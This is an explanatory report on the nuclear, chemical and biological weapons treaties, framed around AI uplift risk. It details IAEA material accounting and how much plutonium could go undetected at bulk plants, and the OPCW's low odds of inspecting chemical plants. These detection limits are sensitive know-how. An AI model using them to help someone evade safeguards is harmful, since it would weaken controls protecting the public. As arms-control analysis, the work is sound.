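# How strong are the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, and what follows for AI risk?

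## What do the three treaties ban, and who runs them?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are the main international agreements against weapons of mass destruction. The NPT took effect in 1970, the BWC in 1975 and the CWC in 1997. Each binds only the states that have joined it, known as its states parties, and almost every country belongs to all three. The treaties differ in what they forbid, and far more in the organisations that run them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks on nuclear material with inspectors, cameras and seals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and military sites. The BWC has a four-person office in Geneva that does not carry out inspections.

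### What each treaty forbids, allows and promises

The NPT aims to keep any state beyond the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) from building a nuclear arsenal (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*). It does not outlaw nuclear weapons. The five powers promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, the treaty affirms every party's right to civil nuclear energy and commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

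The BWC bans biological weapons outright, with the same rules for every member. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. They must destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful purposes, must not help anyone else obtain them, and must take measures at home to stop others from doing so. The article that sets out the ban does not mention use, but the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already forbidden the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the unit describes the convention as "effectively" prohibiting use as well. Research on dangerous microbes for vaccines, treatment and defence remains legal. The parties also promise to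 exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology, and to assist a state endangered by another's violation.

The CWC bans the same activities, from development to transfer, and also explicitly bans use and military preparations for use. It required states to destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, under international inspection. Parties may still work with toxic chemicals for industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against attack. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The treaty promises members freer trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes and help if they face a chemical attack. Like the BWC, the CWC bans agents by their intended purpose rather than by a fixed list, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion.

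| | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| States parties | 191, counting North Korea | 189 | 193 (as of 2025) |
| What it bans | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by all but five parties; any help from those five towards acquisition | Developing, making, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological and toxin weapons | Developing, making, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons |
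| Who inspects | IAEA | Nobody | OPCW |
| Who judges a breach | IAEA Board of Governors, for safeguards agreements; it can report a state to the UN Security Council | No body of its own; a party can complain to the UN Security Council | OPCW Executive Council and the conference of all parties; they can take grave cases to the UN |

The membership totals need some care. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and the other parties have never settled whether it is still a member. The IAEA (2025) counts the instruments of membership that states have deposited, so its total includes North Korea. The BWC's own unit counts 189 parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, while *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190. The table uses the unit's figure.

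The NPT gives no body the job of deciding whether a state has complied with the treaty as a whole, a gap the last row of the table does not show. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*, decides only whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement. Under the BWC, complaints go straight to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto. All five are parties to the BWC, so any of them could block an investigation of itself.

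### The three bodies and their resources

The IAEA is older than the treaty it serves. It opened in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the United Nations, and its job from the start was both to promote civil nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Di Sario puts its staff at about 2,500 and its membership at 180 states. Of those staff, 350 are inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification. The rest pays for work on reactor technology, medicine, food, nuclear safety and administration.

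Figures that the IAEA showed at a symposium in November 2026 give some idea of what the verification money buys. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2024, the IAEA had counted more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Many of these are repeat visits, because inspectors have to return to check whether material has gone missing.

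The agency's funding has not kept pace with this work. Its secretariat proposed raising the 2026 budget with inflation, but member states agreed only to keep it at its 2025 level in nominal terms, which the IAEA treats as a cut of 3.8 percent a year against the proposal. The budget document also lists about €51 million of verification needs for 2026 that fall outside the regular budget and depend on voluntary contributions. The regular budget covers inspections but not most improvements to the system. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes these improvements as increasingly dependent on money, equipment and expertise donated by member states and other partners.

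The OPCW, by contrast, was created by its treaty and works only on that treaty. Its staff of several hundred includes inspectors who visit both military and commercial sites. According to an OPCW recruitment notice, *Inspector (P-3)*, they must also be ready to investigate alleged use of chemical weapons and to carry out challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, one state party can demand a short-notice visit to any site in another.

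The OPCW (2025) approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. That is less than the €87.6 million in its draft budget for 2025 (OPCW, 2024). It plans 210 inspections of civilian chemical industry in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India noted in *Agenda Item 13* (2025) that 241 a year was the established practice before the COVID-19 pandemic. When the conference of states parties adopted the budget, 32 member states were behind on their contributions.

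The BWC has no such organisation. Its Implementation Support Unit, which the states parties fund, is in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. They created the unit only in 2006, more than thirty years after the treaty took effect, and in 2022 they agreed to enlarge it from three people to four. The unit prepares meetings, encourages more states to join, keeps a database of offers and requests for assistance, and handles the annual reports in which states parties describe their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. It has no mandate to check whether those reports are true. Talks on a protocol to strengthen the treaty collapsed in 2001.

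The IAEA spends about five times as much on verification as the OPCW, and the BWC spends nothing. These sums are a poor guide to how well each treaty works. Every figure except the BWC's zero needs adjusting, because nuclear safeguards require measuring material at the same sites year after year, whereas the OPCW samples a large industry. The two organisations' inspection counts also measure different things.

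### Materials, knowledge and barriers

All three treaties have to deal with dual use, meaning that the same materials, equipment or knowledge can serve both peaceful and weapons purposes. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies have used it as a weapon. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could enrich it further for bombs. Researchers who study a virus to make a vaccine learn things that would interest someone who wanted to spread the virus. Governments could not ban these things outright without giving up the water treatment, the electricity and the vaccine, so they kept the technology legal and used the treaties to try to control its purpose, which is much harder to inspect than equipment.

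Two kinds of barrier can stop someone from making a weapon. One is an institutional control, which is made of rules and organisations. For example, a company that wants to sell sensitive equipment abroad must first ask its government for an export licence, which the government can refuse. Such a control works only as long as officials apply it, sellers tell the truth and governments want it to work.

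A physical barrier is an obstacle set by nature or engineering that does not depend on anyone's good faith. The standard example is the difficulty of producing fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium), which every nuclear weapon needs. Neither occurs in nature in that form, and making either takes specialised industrial plant, a lot of money and usually years of work. This would still be true if every state left the NPT.

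Physical and institutional barriers support each other. Because few facilities can produce fissile material, the IAEA knows where to put its cameras and can keep accounts of what goes in and out. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor this way. The BWC Implementation Support Unit describes them as "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal" compared with the other weapons of mass destruction. By that description, biological weapons have the lowest physical barrier of the three, and their treaty also has the weakest institutions.

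Uplift is how much an AI model raises an actor's ability to make a weapon above what other sources allow. It is close to nil if the model repeats what a person could have found in a library in an afternoon, however alarming the text may look, and large if the model gets that person past a problem that would otherwise have stopped the project. Uplift also depends on the actor, since a government laboratory with experienced staff can already do far more than a lone amateur.

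### Four meanings of "strong"

People who call one of these treaties strong or weak often mean different things, and a treaty can be strong in one sense and weak in another.

Some mean that a treaty detects cheating. This is the job of inspectors, and the IAEA's safeguards department also aims to deter proliferation "through the risk of early detection". Confirming that declared material is still where it should be is easier than establishing that a state has no secret material elsewhere. For 2025, the agency gave the fuller assurance, known as the broader conclusion, to 75 states, according to the EU's (2026) statement to the Board of Governors. In Iran, it could not reach any conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities. That is a serious failure of detection, but the agency was able to report it, whereas nobody has the job of reporting a similar gap in biology.

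Others call a treaty strong if it punishes cheating. A treaty with excellent inspectors can still be weak in this sense, because neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can force a country to comply. They can report a violation and suspend some of a member's privileges. Governments decide on sanctions and anything harsher, alone or through the Security Council, and they may have reasons to ignore a violation.

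In a third sense, a treaty is strong if it has good coverage, meaning that it binds all the states it needs to bind. All three treaties do very well by number of members, but that count treats every state alike. The NPT's whole difficulty with coverage is that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside its framework, as Di Sario notes.

Finally, a treaty may be strong because it changes what states do. This meaning matters most, but it is the hardest to test because it requires a comparison with a world without the treaty. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, concedes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the convention lacks an institutional structure and formal verification. Yet biological weapons did not become widespread, as many had feared they would, and Guthrie gives the convention a major part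 of the credit. He may be right, but most armed forces may have had little use for such weapons anyway, and the absence of an arms race cannot by itself show which explanation is correct. SIPRI contrasts the strong norm against biological weapons with the difficulty of building effective institutions on it. In December 2025, for example, the annual BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) could not adopt a programme of work for its own three days.

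These distinctions matter to a current dispute about AI. If a model could give some help with making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, do the controls on nuclear technology justify rating its help to nuclear proliferators as the smaller danger? And what should supporters of an AI treaty copy from these three treaties, or avoid?

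## How does the IAEA check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons?

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse's stock. A state tells the agency what material it has and where, plant operators record every movement, and inspectors compare these records with what they find on site. This method, called material accountancy, works very well for objects that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies. It works less well for powders and liquids, which inspectors have to measure, and it covers only material they know about.

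IAEA safeguards are meant to detect diversion, the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use. The definition in the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) includes removal "for purposes unknown", so the agency can report a problem without finding a bomb or proving that anyone wanted one.

### From declaration to inspection

A state must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and more detail as the project advances. The agency uses the plans to divide the site into material balance areas, zones where it can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. Inspectors later check the finished building against the plans.

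Once the plant is running, the operator records every batch and the state sends the accounts to the IAEA, which matches each site's reported shipments with the receipts at the next site. If one plant reports sending a drum with 100 kg of uranium oxide and the next plant measures 95 kg, someone has to explain the 5 kg difference.

About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory of the plant, and inspectors verify it. They count and weigh items, measure the radiation from closed containers, and take small samples for chemical analysis. They also test the operator's measuring equipment, because a badly calibrated scale would distort the records. Between annual inventories, inspectors make shorter visits to look for sudden losses.

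The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material when no inspector is present. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. Some seals are electronic and log each opening, while others carry unique markings that inspectors can compare with a record. Seals and cameras together give the agency "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where declared material is, so inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it. A broken seal or a failed camera is not evidence of theft, because accidents happen in industrial plants, but inspectors may have to measure the material again.

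### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, the operator and the IAEA calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Receipts include material the plant produced, and shipments include measured waste and other recorded losses. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the inventory finds 597 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF would mean that the plant has more plutonium than its books show.

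The meaning of those 3 kg depends on the type of plant. At a power reactor, where the fuel comes in assemblies with serial numbers, the MUF should be zero, and any other result means someone has made a mistake or material is missing. In a plant that handles material in bulk, the MUF is almost never zero, because powder sticks to equipment, solutions remain in pipes, and every measurement has some error. Inspectors there have to judge whether the MUF is larger than measurement error could explain. They also make their own measurements, because false records could hide missing material.

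According to *Unsafeguardable*, the bulk plants that are hardest to safeguard are those that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel to recover plutonium, or make fresh fuel. At enrichment plants, inspectors must also check that the operator is not enriching uranium beyond the declared level. They wipe surfaces with clean cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, where the composition of microscopic particles can show what material the plant has handled.

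### Significant quantities and deadlines

Because no inspectorate can track every gram of nuclear material, the IAEA plans its work around the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also sets a goal for how quickly it should detect the loss of that amount. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) sets out the standard deadlines.

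| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The deadlines reflect how much work each material would still need before it could go into a weapon, but they are not especially strict. The IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state would need one to three weeks to convert separated plutonium in its usual chemical forms into metal components. The agency could therefore meet its one-month detection goal but raise the alarm only after the components were made, although the estimate leaves out transport and final assembly. It may also extend the deadlines in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

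Critics have long argued that the significant quantities are too large, because a skilled designer could make a weapon with less. The IAEA replies that the quantities allow for unavoidable losses during conversion and manufacture, and should not be confused with critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. These losses explain why the figure for material taken from a plant can exceed the amount in a finished weapon. The IAEA's reply is more convincing for a beginner, who would waste a lot of material, than for an experienced state.

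Lowering the figures would have a cost, which the IAEA's formula for sampling containers makes clear. Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. If it holds N similar containers, and someone would have to empty D of them to obtain a significant quantity, the number to check is

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

where β is the accepted risk of missing the diversion. Take a store with 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. Someone would have to empty four of them to obtain 8 kg. For a 90% chance of selecting at least one empty container, inspectors must check 44. If the IAEA halved the significant quantity to 4 kg, D would fall to two and they would have to check 69. That is perfectly feasible with more money and staff. At a large bulk plant, however, the agency has trouble detecting the loss of even the present quantity.

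### A worked example

The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% at a reprocessing plant. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, one standard deviation, the usual measure of the spread of errors, is 80 kg.

Even if nobody has taken anything, the MUF will vary around zero with that spread. The IAEA must choose a threshold above which it treats the result as an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5%, it has to set the threshold at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would exceed this threshold only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger:

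**3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities**

Losing one significant quantity (8 kg) would shift the expected result by only a tenth of a standard deviation. This would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%, so the annual balance would be practically useless for detecting such a loss.

The example is close to a real plant. Lyman, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the plant that Japan was building at Rokkasho. Miller assumed the same 1% uncertainty and an annual balance, and arrived at 246 kg. The IAEA once used a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could realistically detect. It later dropped that goal, which some observers took as a move to stricter standards. Lyman suspected that dropping it also served to hide how poor the method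 was. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) similarly concluded that many bombs' worth of material could leave fuel plants without timely detection.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to one method at one kind of plant. Most states have no large reprocessing plant, and in 2005 Rokkasho was the only large commercial one where the IAEA was applying safeguards. Someone also couldn't just carry away 264 kg, because there are other obstacles besides the annual balance.

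### Frequent balances, better measurement and surveillance

One remedy is to close the balance more often. Less plutonium then passes through the plant in each period, so the same percentage error represents fewer kilograms.

| Balance closed | Plutonium handled per period | One standard deviation | Loss detectable with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
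| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

In theory, a weekly balance could make a sudden loss of 8 kg detectable, and Miller's calculation gave a similar result. But Lyman points out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators instead use near-real-time accountancy, in which they measure or estimate the material inside the equipment while the plant is running. Shortening the period between balances does not reduce the errors in those estimates, and the table does not include them.

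More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, 52 independent weekly tests would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year. To prevent this, the IAEA would have to raise the alarm threshold and lose part of the gain from more frequent balances. A slow loss spread over the whole year is also harder to detect than a sudden one. Real plants have both random measurement errors and errors from faulty calibration. If the weekly errors were purely random, they would partly cancel out, and the agency could detect a total loss of about 37 kg over the year. If they all came from the same faulty calibration, they would add up, and the detectable loss would again be 264 kg.

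Halving the measurement uncertainty to 0.5% would halve the detectable annual loss to 132 kg, which is still more than 16 significant quantities. The uncertainty would have to fall to about 0.03% for an annual balance to detect a loss of 8 kg. Lyman saw little sign of progress, because the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1%, the same as in 1990. The 2022 glossary also gives 1%. But the agency derived that figure from operating experience in the 1970s, so the lack of change is weak evidence about what the best modern instruments can do. Scrap and waste remain much harder to measure, with expected uncertainties of 4% and 25%.

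Surveillance, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the stock. Someone who takes plutonium has to move it out of the plant, past cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits. A material balance that would miss the loss of 8 kg is therefore less worrying if the plant has few ways out and inspectors can watch all of them. How much less is hard to say, because the chance that a camera will capture a clever theft cannot be calculated as precisely as the figures in the table above.

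Lyman's paper describes two cases that show how these methods performed in working plants. In the first, at a Japanese fuel plant in Tokaimura, plutonium powder had built up inside the sealed boxes where workers handled it, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The instruments that measured the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It wanted the operator to open the boxes and recover the powder. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By November 1996, years after the accounts first showed the discrepancy, the operator had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

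The other case was a leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, where the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, was responsible for safeguards. A broken pipe released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. Several safety instruments had failed, and staff got their first warning eight months after the leak began, when they noticed an abnormal difference in the accounts between the plutonium shipped to the plant and the amount measured there. The operator had described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. Because the leak was an accident and nobody was trying to deceive the inspectors, it does not directly test safeguards against a state. Still, the loss was more than twenty significant quantities, and the goal was to detect the loss of just one within a month.

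Designers can avoid some of these problems by planning for inspection before construction starts, for example by leaving fewer places where powder can collect. Xinhua reported that the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, speaking at the agency's November 2026 symposium, named closer work with industry on such designs as one of the main advances since 2022.

### What the agreements cover

The IAEA's right to make these checks comes from agreements with individual states. Under the NPT, every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control, whether or not the state has declared it. The five nuclear powers have voluntary agreements under which they offer a list of facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel,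 which are outside the treaty, accept safeguards only on specified items.

Comprehensive agreements have some gaps. Full accounting begins only when material is pure enough for fuel manufacture or enrichment, not at the mine. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine fuel, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency. *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) mentions continuing talks on such an arrangement for Australia.

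States with little or no nuclear material can adopt a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures. The original version suspended even the requirement to submit an initial report on the state's material and the IAEA's right to verify it. The Board of Governors replaced that text in 2005, but 13 states still used it in mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

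A larger weakness was that inspectors concentrated on declared sites, even though comprehensive agreements had always covered undeclared material. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* says this focus changed in the early 1990s, after Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered, South Africa admitted that it had dismantled one, and North Korea failed to declare its nuclear activities accurately. Between 1991 and 1993, the Board asked the agency to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA 2013).

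In 1997 that effort produced the model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, certain nuclear waste, nuclear-related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the usual measuring points. To look for traces of undeclared nuclear work, they can also sample air, water, soil or dust at a location they choose. They still need further approval from the Board to sample across a whole region.

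By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force, including 138 with comprehensive agreements. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* calls the combination of a comprehensive agreement and a protocol the "gold standard" and finds that 73% of states without nuclear weapons had it at the end of 2024. The EU noted that Guinea and Somalia joined this group in 2026. Uptake of the protocol is impressive given that it is voluntary, but a state with something to hide can decline to join.

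### Directing effort state by state

The IAEA used to set the number and type of inspections mainly by facility, so it inspected similar reactors in similar ways even if their countries' other nuclear capabilities differed. Since the early 2000s, it has gradually moved to a state-level approach, which considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole.

Analysts first work out every technically plausible path by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable material. One path might combine fuel from a declared reactor with a secret reprocessing plant, while another might consist entirely of secret facilities. The analysts estimate how long each path would take and classify it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). The agency checks short paths and those involving sensitive material or technology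 more often and more intensively. The analysts take account of how well the state cooperates, which type of agreement it has and what the agency has already concluded about it, but they do not judge whether its government wants a bomb.

Some member states asked the IAEA to clarify the concept, and the agency assured them that it was working within the existing legal framework (IAEA, 2014). By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of the method to 45 states, all with an Additional Protocol and a clean record. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

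Giving some countries more attention than others makes sense. A country with one research reactor and no enrichment or reprocessing technology needs less attention than one that could produce fissile material within months, and the IAEA's budget barely grows, so it has to prioritize. But the estimate of how long a path would take depends on what the agency knows about the country. If the country had a secret enrichment plant, the path could be shorter than the analysts thought. Lyman also worried in 2005 that the emphasis on whole-country assessments would distract the IAEA from improving basic accountancy at declared plants.

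### The results for 2025

The latest annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which the Board discussed in June 2026, covers 2025. For that year, 75 states received the broader conclusion that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Another 63 had both agreements in force, but the agency was still evaluating whether it could conclude the same about them. This does not mean that it suspected them. For such states, it can normally confirm that declared material remained in peaceful use, but cannot yet give an assurance about undeclared material.

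Even the broader conclusion means only that the IAEA evaluated all the information it had and found no indication of diversion, of misuse of declared plants or of undeclared activities. The agency itself says that absolute assurance is impossible.

According to the EU, wartime conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some previously declared material there, so the country could not receive the broader conclusion. The inspectors found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern. Inspectors have also been unable to verify material in Iran, including highly enriched uranium, which the EU blamed on Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

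Outsiders cannot easily check how well the IAEA meets its own goals at particular plants, because a confidentiality clause bars it from sharing what it learns from inspections, with narrow exceptions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). States would probably not open sensitive plants without such a promise. But confidentiality means that much of the public evidence about failures comes from leaks, official admissions and old disputes, and these cases may not be typical.

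### What inspectors can detect, and what they cannot stop

Safeguards work best when a state has declared its material and lets inspectors see it. A missing fuel assembly or the removal of a large share of a plant's stock is hard to hide. Small losses at large bulk-handling plants are much harder to detect, though surveillance partly makes up for the weakness in material accounting.

Undeclared plants are the greater problem, because a secret facility with its own supply of uranium does not appear in the IAEA's accounts of declared material. The agency has to look for it using satellite images, trade data, environmental samples and information from governments. The Additional Protocol improves its chances, but Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that the agency would find every undeclared activity at an undeclared site.

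Detection also depends on some cooperation from the state under inspection. The team that developed the safeguards at Rokkasho named "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator as the most important factor in their success. A hostile government could refuse visits or withhold records, and inspectors have no power to force their way in. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations and access it would not be able to conclude that no material had been diverted. In November, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of an enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Such a refusal is a warning, but it leaves other governments unsure whether the state has a bomb programme or is making a political protest.

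*Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?* cites a 2006 US Energy Department document, which acknowledged that no technology built into an enrichment or reprocessing plant could prevent a country from turning the plant to military use. Inspectors cannot seize plutonium or shut down a plant. Safeguards therefore deter a state only if it expects inspectors to expose a diversion early enough for other governments to act, and believes that those governments will.

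## How does the OPCW check a ban on chemicals that industry also uses?

States declare their chemical plants to the OPCW, and inspectors visit about one in 25 of the larger ones each year to check that they match their declarations. The OPCW cannot rely on counting a few rare materials, as nuclear safeguards do, because most of the chemicals that could go into a weapon are ordinary industrial goods. It has also verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. This was slow and expensive, but simpler than checking industry in one respect, because nobody disputed what the material was for.

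### A ban on purposes

Article II of the convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include military uses that do not rely on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

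This is the general-purpose criterion. The words about types and quantities matter most to inspectors, who have to infer a site's intentions from the chemicals it holds. A waterworks has an obvious reason to keep a few weeks' supply of chlorine, but a company has no obvious reason to stock tonnes of a nerve agent precursor if it sells nothing that contains or requires it.

The chemical weapons treaty lets police hold tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare, so whether it is legal depends on its purpose. At the end of 2024, 137 states had declared that they possessed riot control agents. That autumn, Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine an incident near the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in a grenade shell and in soil from a trench, according to the OPCW's (2025) annual report on 2024.

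The negotiators had reasons not to rely only on a list of banned poisons. Chlorine and phosgene, two of the main gases of the First World War, are now raw materials for plastics. Listing them would have outlawed a large part of the chemical industry, but omitting them would have let armies use them again. A state could also have evaded a list by inventing a new compound. The negotiators had a model in the BWC's purpose test. The CWC's definition also covers munitions and their contents "together or separately", so an empty shell designed to spread nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

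A ban that depends on purpose is hard to check because purpose can't be measured. If 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, the IAEA has a problem whatever the explanation. Most toxic chemicals have no equivalent threshold, because an amount that would be alarming in a small laboratory may be a morning's production at a large plant.

### The three schedules

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what states must declare and which plants the OPCW may routinely inspect. The ban itself also covers chemicals that are not on the lists. For example, an army that used chlorine as a weapon would violate the treaty even though chlorine is unlisted. States can amend the schedules, as they did to add the Novichok nerve agents.

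The table combines the convention's declaration thresholds with the OPCW's figures for the end of 2024.

| Category | What it covers | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close precursors with few peaceful uses, such as sarin | Nearly any production | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | Riskier chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 (18%) |
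| Schedule 3 | Mass-produced chemicals with a weapons history or use, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making organic chemicals that are on no schedule | Usually 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

The thresholds for inspection are generally higher than those for declaration, so only 5,072 of the 5,502 declared facilities were open to routine inspection. Plants making unlisted chemicals account for 88% of those open to inspection. Many of them can switch between products, so their equipment could be more useful to a weapons programme than that of a huge plant built to make a single Schedule 3 chemical.

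Companies report their figures to a national authority, which sends them to the OPCW in The Hague. Britain declared its 2024 activities in March 2025 and its plans for 2026 in August and September, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*. Only 76 of the 102 states that submitted a declaration of past activities in 2024 met the deadline.

States must also declare trade in scheduled chemicals, but these records are much less exact than nuclear accounts. For 2023, states reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567, or 70%. Many discrepancies have innocent causes, such as a cargo that leaves one port in December and reaches another in January, but with so many of them, a real diversion would be hard to notice. The records for Schedule 1 chemicals match far more often.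 States declared 29 transfers, and sender and receiver both reported 28 of them. Close accounting is therefore possible for chemicals when the quantities are small and the buyers few, but Schedule 3 trade came to about 569,000 tonnes and involved 124 states.

### What a routine inspection can find

Under the convention, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site, and the visit may last up to four days. For Schedule 3 and unlisted plants, it gives five days' notice and normally has one day on site. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2024, the average visit took about 21 inspector-days at a Schedule 1 facility (for example, three inspectors for a week) and about eight at an unlisted plant.

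None of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 ended with an "uncertainty", in the OPCW's terminology. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Three teams arrived at plants that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in the declarations. The inspections therefore mostly find incomplete or incorrect declarations. Finding these has some value, because inspectors need accurate declarations to choose which sites to visit, but it is little evidence that inspections would catch someone determined to cheat.

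The odds of a visit are low. If every unlisted plant had the same 3% chance a year, each would have a 27% chance of being inspected in a decade. In practice, the OPCW lowers the odds for some sites it has already inspected. The convention also caps inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted plants at 20 a year in any one country, so in a country with 1,000 such plants, at most 2% can be inspected each year. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, averaged more than two visits per location in 2024.

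A 3% chance of inspection may still be enough to deter a company from violating the ban, since exposure could ruin it. It would do less to deter a government, which could build a secret plant and not declare it. Routine inspections make it riskier to misuse existing large civilian plants, but they cannot rule out a dedicated military plant.

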